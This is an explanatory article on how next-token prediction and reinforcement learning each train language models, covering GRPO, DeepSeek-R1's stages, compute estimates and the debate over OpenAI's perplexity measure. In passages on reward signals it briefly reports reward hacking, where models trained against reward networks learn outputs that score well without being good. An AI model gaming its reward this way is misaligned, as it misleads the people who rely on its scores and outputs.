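# Reinforcement learning's growing share of AI training and the role of next-token prediction

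## How a language model is trained: next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it by next-token prediction, which adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text. They then train it by reinforcement learning (RL), which has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it to make its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Since late 2024, developers have put much more computing power into RL, which raises the question of whether next-token prediction now matters less.

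In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should measure progress by how well their models predict text. On his account, next-token prediction creates a model's abilities and RL is one of several ways to bring them out, although newer methods can blur the line. He also conceded, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports, that a model becomes far more capable when it writes out its reasoning before answering, yet its prediction score does not improve. The blogger thezvi welcomed the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but objected that such a measure misses "at least half the picture". Judging between these views requires knowing what next-token prediction and RL each compute, and the two computations are more similar than their names suggest.

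### Next-token prediction

Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Only one of these numbers enters the training objective, namely the probability of the token that actually follows. The cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $x_t$ for the $t$-th of $T$ tokens, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. A lower $L$ is better. $L$ is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is $e^{L}$.

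Suppose a sentence begins "The capital" and continues "of France is". If the model gives probability 0.8 to "of", 0.25 to "France" and 0.5 to "is", the three losses are 0.22, 1.39 and 0.69 in natural logarithms, and their average is 0.77. That corresponds to a perplexity of 2.15, the uncertainty of a choice among slightly more than two equally likely tokens. More than half of the total loss comes from "France". A model that used earlier paragraphs about French history might give that word a probability of 0.5 instead, which would lower the average loss to 0.54. Because a model can reduce its loss by using anything in the preceding text that helps predict the next token, this simple objective can reward a good deal of knowledge. The loss cannot reach zero because text is not completely predictable, and Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

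Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how quickly the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data.

### The stages and their objectives

Pretraining is the first and by far the broadest stage. It trains the model to minimize next-token loss and produces a base model, which continues text but has had no separate training in answering questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

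Mid-training applies the same loss to selected data, often rich in worked reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats it as a separate stage, but the boundary with pretraining is loose because only the choice of text differs. DeepSeek instead describes a "cooldown phase" within pretraining, which used only naturally occurring web text.

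Developers then train the model on prompts paired with the responses they want, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The objective is again cross-entropy. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) therefore count fine-tuning as part of next-token prediction.

The objective changes only with RL. The model now produces the text itself, and training seeks to raise the average score of what it produces. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, set this objective beside the next-token loss and write it as

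$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\, r(o) \,\right]$$

where $q$ is a task drawn from a collection $D$, $o$ is the model's output, $r(o)$ is the reward for that output, and $\pi_\theta$ (the "policy", in the vocabulary of RL) is the model, regarded as a rule for choosing tokens.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network that developers have trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reasoning models rely more on verifiable rewards, which a program can check. DeepSeek gave a mathematical answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and it ran the model's programs against test cases. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did not use a reward network for reasoning tasks, because it had observed that a model trained for a long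 time against one tends to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

Verification also has to be quick. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares a robot arm learning to load a dishwasher with a model learning to write proofs. Each attempt by the arm can take several minutes and yields a single score, whereas the model can write many candidate proofs in parallel and a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) can test them automatically. Developers therefore apply RL most heavily in mathematics and programming. They still pretrain the model first. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 by pretraining followed by many thousands of steps of RL.

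### Reinforcement learning, step by step

The trainer (the program that runs the training) draws a task, such as a competition problem with a known answer, and has the model write several complete attempts at it, called rollouts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. A checker scores each rollout. The trainer then subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score to get that rollout's advantage, which is positive if the rollout did better than average and negative if it did worse. Finally, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more probable in their contexts and the tokens of rollouts with negative advantage less probable.

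The mathematics behind the last move is short. A checker that returns 1 or 0 has no slope to follow, so the trainer cannot differentiate the reward. It can, however, differentiate the probability of producing each rollout. Written out, $J$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, r(o)$ over all possible outputs. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a rollout's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The result is the policy gradient:

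$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, A(o) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) \,\right], \qquad A(o) = r(o) - b$$

The baseline $b$ is a fixed number for the task, ideally the average reward. Subtracting it from the reward makes the gradient estimate from a few rollouts much less noisy. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the weights are.

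Apart from its sign and the averaging over length, the sum in this formula is the same as the one in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. But here the text comes from the model instead of a corpus, and each rollout has a weight, $A(o)$, which may be negative. Tsilivis and colleagues describe the procedure as guess-and-check, in which the model guesses, a reward function checks the guesses, and the model is trained on them with a next-token loss weighted by reward. Because the weight applies to the whole rollout, an update that reinforces a successful solution also reinforces any false start in it. Only averaging over many rollouts separates the useful steps from the incidental ones.

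A toy experiment by the same group shows the effect of the weighting. They trained small models on strings of 50 values, each +1 or −1, followed by their product. A quarter of the examples included the intermediate products, and the rest gave only the final answer. After next-token training, the models reproduced this mixture. They wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got those answers right. Otherwise they guessed and were right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. The simplest form of RL that the group tried keeps only the correct answers and trains the model on them. Worked solutions make up 0.25/0.625, or 40%, of those answers. If the model reproduces each new mixture as faithfully as the first, each round doubles the odds of a worked solution, and after three rounds their share is 73%. In the experiments, the accuracy of the model's most probable answer rose from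 chance to 100% within a handful of RL updates. The answers also grew from one token to 50, although the reward depended only on correctness and not on length.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

How to estimate the baseline is a practical question. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written output. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, and its task is a hard one when a long solution may reverse direction halfway. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and takes the average reward of the group as the baseline. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

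$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take four rollouts of which one succeeds, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, the values are +1.5 and −0.5.) The trainer then raises the probability of every token in the one success and lowers, about a third as strongly, that of the tokens in each failure.

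Rare successes count for more. A single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, while in a group with 15 successes each one gets only +0.26. If all the rollouts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that filters out such groups. Because an advantage has meaning only relative to the other rollouts, GRPO usually needs many more of them per task than PPO does, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a mathematics benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. GRPO mainly saves the tuning and the second network.

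The full objective adds two safeguards:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The first concerns stale rollouts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the weights after each, so by the later batches the model differed slightly from the one that had written the rollouts. The ratio $\rho_i$ corrects for this. It starts at 1, where the gradient reduces to the policy gradient above, and the clip removes the incentive to raise a good rollout's probability beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value in one round. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limit would be 1.2 times the old value. DeepSeek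 set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which raises the limit to 11 times, because a tighter limit cut off the gradient for too many tokens.

The second safeguard is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In practice, it holds the model only weakly to the pretrained predictor. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty tied the model to a recent version of itself. Some later work omits the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, which does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics.

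### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with an unusually full account of its training. It began with an experiment, R1-Zero, in which it applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base with no fine-tuning on examples. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and over 10,400 steps that makes about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated between the two objectives:

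| Stage | Material | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (DeepSeek-V3-Base) | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books | Next-token loss |
| Cold start | Thousands of readable worked solutions | Next-token loss |
| First RL stage | The model's rollouts on reasoning tasks | Reward from rule-based checks, plus a bonus for keeping to one language |
| Second fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Next-token loss |
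| Second RL stage | The model's rollouts on reasoning tasks and general requests | Reward from rule-based checks and the language bonus, plus reward networks for helpfulness and harmlessness |

DeepSeek used the reward networks only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, gives another reason for this order: rule-based rewards safely establish the model's reasoning before less reliable scores are added.

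The fine-tuning and RL stages were less separate than they appear in the table. To make the cold-start examples, DeepSeek took rollouts from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. Human annotators also helped revise and check them. DeepSeek made the 600,000 reasoning examples in a similar way, sampling several responses per prompt from the model after its first RL stage and keeping only the correct ones. Both fine-tuning stages used next-token prediction as the loss, but a reward had selected much of the text. This is almost the same as the filtering in the toy experiment, with weight 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one.

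DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, which gives some idea of what each contributed. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 15.6% of problems at the start of R1-Zero's training, and the cold-start model solved 59.0%. The first RL stage raised this to 74.0%, the second fine-tuning to 78.1% and the last RL stage to 79.8%. The largest jump came from a few thousand examples under the next-token loss, but prediction was not solely responsible, because the examples derived from R1-Zero, which had reached 77.9% by RL. The jump indicates that imitation can pass reasoning found through reward into another copy of the same base model with little training. The last RL stage made a larger difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, raising the score from 62.1% to 87.6%.

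### Counting the compute

Researchers compare stages by their FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. For pretraining a simple rule suffices:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the weights) and $D$ the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the derivation. Running the model on a token, the forward pass, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to obtain the gradient takes about twice as many. That makes six, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) still treats the rule as the common approximation. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for any one token, and it is the active ones that do the work, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

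RL needs an extra term because the model must first generate the text it learns from. Generating each token takes one forward pass, or about $2N$ operations, and learning from it takes about $6N$ more. If every rollout is used in one update, generation accounts for a quarter of the $8N$ total, or less if a KL penalty requires the reference model to process the text too. By this count, generation takes more computation than learning only when fewer than a third of the generated tokens are used in an update. This can happen on hard tasks, for example, when every rollout in most groups fails and the trainer discards those groups.

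Generation may occupy the hardware for much longer than its share of the operations implies, because a model can learn from all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write them one after another. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown notes that writing one token at a time eventually makes delay a bottleneck. DeepSeek allowed rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536 for R1-Zero, and drafted several tokens ahead to shorten the wait for the longest rollouts.

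The rule is also less accurate for rollouts of that length. The 2020 derivation leaves out the compute used to relate each token to those before it, which is reasonable when the network's internal vectors have many more entries than one twelfth of the text's length in tokens. That threshold was about 85 entries for the study's 1,024-token texts, but it is about 2,700 at 32,768 tokens and 5,500 at 65,536. An estimate of RL compute from parameters and tokens alone will therefore tend to be too low.

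## The view that the pretrained predictor still sets what a model can do

Pachocki firmly believes that a finished model's abilities come from pretraining, a question that can't be settled by counting the operations used in each training stage. In his essay, published through OpenAI on 22 November 2026, he describes the pretrained model as a "compressor" and treats RL, like prompting and fine-tuning, as a way to elicit what the compressor can already do. If he is right, RL's growing share of compute affects how much of a model's ability users see, while the quality of the predictor limits that ability. He therefore wants developers to track that quality and agree on limits to it.

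The textbook author Sebastian Raschka draws much the same division in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). He argues that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. The harness, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, then lets it apply what it knows.

### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Pachocki treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent terms, which they are in a precise sense. A lossless compressor turns a text into a string of bits from which a receiver can recover the text exactly. An efficient one spends few bits on what the receiver could have expected and more on surprises. If a model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, encoding that token takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, a quantity called its surprisal. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, adds up the surprisals to get the shortest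 code for a whole text:

$$\text{bits}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{T\,L(\theta)}{\ln 2}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss computed with natural logarithms, so the code's length is the loss multiplied by a constant and by the number of tokens. Training that lowers the loss on a text shortens its code by the same proportion.

Arithmetic coding comes very close to this minimum. The sender and the receiver both have the model. They start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the part for the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and so on.

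In the earlier example, "The capital of France is", the last three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5. If each token's share lies at the lower end of the current interval, "of" narrows the interval to 0–0.8, "France" to 0–0.2 and "is" to 0–0.1. The sender then needs only enough binary digits to pick out a number in that last interval. Four zeros are enough, because every binary fraction that begins 0.0000 is below 0.0625. The receiver, who knows that three tokens are coming, runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and at each step picks the token whose share contains the number.

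The theoretical minimum here is $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.32 bits. If the model gave "France" a probability of 0.5, the final interval would be 0–0.2, which three zeros are enough to identify. Doubling the probability of that one token saves one bit. The loss from rounding up to whole bits occurs once per text, not once per token, and Greene puts it at a couple of bits for a long sequence.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. Encoding a text in $n$ bits in effect assigns it a probability of $2^{-n}$, so we can predict which continuation will follow by comparing their code lengths.

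The count doesn't include the model, because the receiver already has it. A model that had memorized a text could therefore encode it in almost no bits without having learned anything useful beyond that text. This is why developers measure the loss on data held out of training.

Compression is connected with intelligence because a model can use any regularity it has learned to encode a text in fewer bits, whether that regularity is a rule of grammar, the behaviour of a programming language or the logic of a proof. A model that can follow a proof will assign the conclusion a higher probability than a model that has only learned how proofs tend to sound.

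But the objective counts every token equally, and the tokens that need such understanding may be rare. If a model learned to give probability 0.9 instead of 0.1 to one decisive token in every thousand, its average loss would fall by only about 0.002. A model could therefore gain an important ability with almost no change in its loss, and an equally small drop could come from many slight improvements in phrasing.

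### OpenAI's figures

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures its base models on a fixed, held-out snapshot of its own code. Pachocki linked several levels of the score, a log-perplexity, to model abilities. The second and third columns of the table below convert the log-perplexity, which uses natural logarithms according to Raschka, into bits per token and perplexity.

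| Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki ties to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Below 1.15 | Below 2.23 | Recent models | Transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.14 | A recent model | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
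| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Models to come | Further transformative capabilities, as yet unknown |

The score improved unevenly between these points. As thezvi reads OpenAI's chart, it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 scores much lower than GPT-5.2, and a further internal model scores lower still. The gap between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 is 0.15, nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

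By this measure, the model at 0.76 would store the test code in only about a sixth fewer bits than GPT-4, but small differences per token multiply over a longer passage. With an average gain of 0.15 per token, a passage of 100 tokens becomes $e^{15}$, or roughly 3.3 million, times more probable. A change of that size could plausibly decide whether a model succeeds in writing 100 tokens of correct code in one go.

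Pachocki bases his argument partly on the range of abilities that have appeared as loss has fallen. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, at a time when OpenAI was measuring perplexity on older datasets. He adds that loss stays informative while benchmarks become less useful. GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and giving most modern tests to those two models would make little sense.

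The order of events also supports his view that RL amplified an ability next-token prediction had already produced. By his account, GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, which prompted OpenAI to develop the ability further and build reasoning models.

The mechanics of RL give this view some support. A group of rollouts that all fail teaches the model nothing, so RL with a pass-or-fail reward can begin only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. This does not show that the pretrained model limits what RL can eventually teach, because each round of training changes the model that makes the next attempts, and it may later solve problems that it could not solve at first. Experiments that give base models very many attempts can test whether this happens.

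Pachocki's most striking evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, which is a good test because no model can have memorized the answers. According to his account in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, after the upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki infers that deep learning research could change just as suddenly.

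### Doubts about the measurement

According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI and compute, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small. Such an artefact could arise in several ways, which would distort different parts of the curve.

One is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, OpenAI changed to o200k with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for the change. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. Suppose two models compress a piece of code equally well, each with a total loss of 12 in natural-logarithm units. The loss per token is 1.0 if the tokenizer cuts the code into 12 tokens and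 1.2 if it cuts the code into 10.

If o200k splits OpenAI's code into fewer tokens than cl100k did, failing to correct for the switch would have made the later models look worse than they were. Part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could then hide real progress. But a single tokenizer change at GPT-4o could not explain a fall that began with GPT-5.3.

The dataset's small size seems a weaker explanation for that fall. Every model predicts the same tokens, so unusually easy code in the sample would improve every model's score and largely cancel out in a comparison. Chance alone would also be unlikely to produce a long plateau followed by a series of improvements. A more serious risk is that OpenAI has used this dataset as its main benchmark. A team that keeps the design choices that lower one score will gradually fit its models to that score, even if no model trains on the test data.

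The content of the dataset matters more than its size. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) observed in *Paloma* that researchers commonly report perplexity on a single block of held-out data that mixes many kinds of language. They built a benchmark that instead measures a model's fit to 546 separate domains. OpenAI's main test set, by contrast, covers only one company's code. A developer can lower the loss on code by training on more code, and Raschka considers adjusting the share of code in training data a likely source of future gains. The loss in OpenAI's series could therefore fall steeply while prediction of text about history or medicine improved much less. If later training data included newer code from the same company, it would also closely resemble the test snapshot, even if the snapshot itself was kept out of training.

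Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported that MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi's collection of responses. Microsoft used the same tokenizer and data, so the two models' scores are directly comparable. A second developer has now scored well below GPT-4's 0.91, which makes it less likely that the recent scores depend on some peculiarity of OpenAI's training. However, one model can't confirm the shape of the curve over time, and the test covers only code.

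Most companies have neither OpenAI's test set nor its tokenizer. Suleyman suggests they may have to report bits per byte, which divides the length of the compressed text by the length of the original file. This removes the effect of the tokenizer, because a file has the same number of bytes however a model splits it into tokens. In the example above, both models would get the same score. Developers would still need to agree on a new evaluation dataset.

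### The flat stretch of 2023 to 2025

If the plateau is real, it is the most informative part of the series, because the models improved a lot while the predictor barely changed. thezvi concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change of pace on four measures of ability and found that three accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Its results fitted a single straight line, and Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent RL training has not concentrated on that kind of setting. If so, abilities grew faster where developers applied RL, which is hard to explain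 if the pretrained predictor alone determines what a model can do. But Epoch AI also notes that developers began to use more RL, written reasoning and more compute for answering within the same few months, so the timing cannot isolate the effect of RL.

Pachocki can accept all of this. He would reply that GPT-4 had the latent ability to reason in writing, and that developers spent the following years eliciting it. New kinds of abilities, such as solving open mathematical problems, appeared only when the loss fell again. On this reading, the plateau shows how long developers can keep benefiting from one level of prediction.

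The two sides thus agree about what happened but mean different things by what a model "can do". For a user, a model gains an ability when RL lets it solve a problem it couldn't solve before. Pachocki counts the ability as already present if some method could bring it out. His definition is coherent but risks being circular. If every gain from RL counts as proof that the ability was already there, no result of RL could count against him. To be informative, his claim needs an independent test of what the base model contained. The series doesn't provide one, because its number for GPT-4 would be the same whether or not GPT-4 could have been trained to do what GPT-5.2 does.

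The plateau also doesn't show that more pretraining had stopped improving models. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traced the pause in scaling up pretraining to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the growth of earlier GPT models. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and probably more. He put OpenAI's total at the start of that year at around 500,000, and the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI instead gave GPT-5 less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so the plateau is weak evidence about how much scaling up pretraining would have improved scores.

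OpenAI's choice may still show what the company believed would help at the time. You thinks that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster. More pretraining had evidently not guaranteed a more useful coding model. This counts against the view that the predictor sets the limit, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. A smaller model can predict code better than a larger one if its training data or methods are better, and Anthropic has published no comparable loss for Claude.

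### From a lower loss to greater ability

The renewed fall in 2026 coincides with the results that Pachocki finds most impressive. thezvi does not doubt his account of the mathematics but points out that everything in AI tends to improve over time, so a correlation between loss and ability is expected. The model at 0.76 may also have had newer RL training, more time to reason or better tools than its predecessor. OpenAI would have to apply the same post-training to base models with different losses and compare the results to isolate the effect of prediction. Raschka finds it fascinating how well the score still tracks perceived performance, and would like to see it plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. That would help separate the effects of larger runs and better methods, but it would not identify the cause of the abilities.

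OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If the AI systems that contributed were reasoning models, as seems likely, then RL has helped lower the pretraining loss. Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and the better models that result are better at producing such ideas. Pretraining and RL would then each influence the other, and a lower loss would no longer be due to pretraining alone.

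Among the four drawbacks Mint reports is the concession that chain of thought does not lower perplexity. RL has trained reasoning models to work something out before they predict a token, but the test leaves no room for this. OpenAI also scores the base model, before RL has added anything. The series can therefore show that prediction has improved, but not how much RL has contributed or which of the two has mattered more.

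Even as a measure of prediction, the score can rank a model below one that is right less often. PYMNTS cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. This is because the score uses a logarithm, which gives heavy weight to confident mistakes. For example, suppose model A ranks the correct token first in nine cases out of ten, with a probability of 0.6 each time, but gives it only 0.001 in the tenth. Its average loss is 1.15. Model B ranks the correct token first in only seven cases, also at 0.6, and gives it 0.3 in the other three. Its average loss is 0.72, which is the better score even though A's first choice is correct more often. Differences this extreme are unlikely between successive models from one company, but they could matter in comparisons between developers.

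Equal steps in loss also need not be equal steps in ability. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likens loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not proportional to it. Pachocki accepts a similar point when he predicts that smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as the loss nears its floor. That floor is unknown. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but about a quarter if it were 0.3.

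This makes the view difficult to test by its own measure. A steep fall in the score counts as progress, and so does a shallow one near the floor. Knowing the score also doesn't let anyone predict what a model will be able to do. Pachocki stresses that no one knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Almost any notable new ability in that range would therefore fit the prediction.

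Comparing MAI-2 Base with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol could test this view more sharply, since the two have similar scores but come from different developers. If the predictor sets the limit, equally thorough post-training should give them roughly the same abilities, at least in programming, where the score applies most directly. A large and lasting gap would mean that something the loss does not capture, in the base models or in their post-training, also helps determine what a model can do.

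## The view that reinforcement learning is now the main source of new ability

OpenAI's models went from failing most competition mathematics problems in early 2024 to solving most of them a year later, and many observers credit RL. Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI and chip industries, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute". They claim that once a good base model exists, RL supplies most of the further ability. They still think developers need pretraining, and they say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google also gained from it.

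### The first reasoning models

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the large-scale RL algorithm that trains o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and compares the model with GPT-4o, which had no such training. The percentages below are for one answer per question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
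| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | Rating of 808, 11th percentile | Rating of 1,673, 89th percentile |

The gains are largest on problems that take many steps. o1 made 72% fewer errors than GPT-4o on AIME but only about 23% fewer on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

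OpenAI then trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* takes its results from a chart OpenAI showed at o3's launch, which plots both models' accuracy on a version of AIME during training. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. A curve of this kind is stronger evidence that RL caused the gain than a comparison of finished models, which may differ in many other ways.

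DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest example, because RL without any prior fine-tuning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports 77.9%, but the figure circulating in early 2025 was 71.0%, as in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).) Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's.

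DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The reward covered only the final answer and the format, yet R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions, check its own work and try alternative approaches. DeepSeek wrote of the model, "We simply provide it with the right incentives". R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1, which had learned from readable worked examples, on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%) and on GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 71.5%). These results fit DeepSeek's suspicion, but R1 also had a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. R1 also did much better than R1-Zero at programming.

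However, DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and with it many traces of reasoning. These enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and RL could then reinforce the good ones. DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Its experiment is strong evidence that RL can produce a large gain without human demonstrations in post-training, but much weaker evidence that the gain depended little on next-token prediction.

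### How much pretraining would have matched o1

Test scores alone don't show how RL compares with more pretraining, so Epoch AI estimated the pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. To match it on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much.

Epoch AI first took the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve, $f$, that relates pretraining compute to score. It then found the amount of compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4o:

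$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(\text{score of o1})}{\text{training compute of GPT-4o}}$$

The result depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Going from 50% to 77%, roughly the two models' scores on GPQA Diamond, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.35. If ten times the pretraining compute multiplies the odds by 3.5, this improvement takes about nine times the compute. If it multiplies them by only 2.5, the improvement takes 21 times the compute, and if it multiplies them by 5, less than six times.

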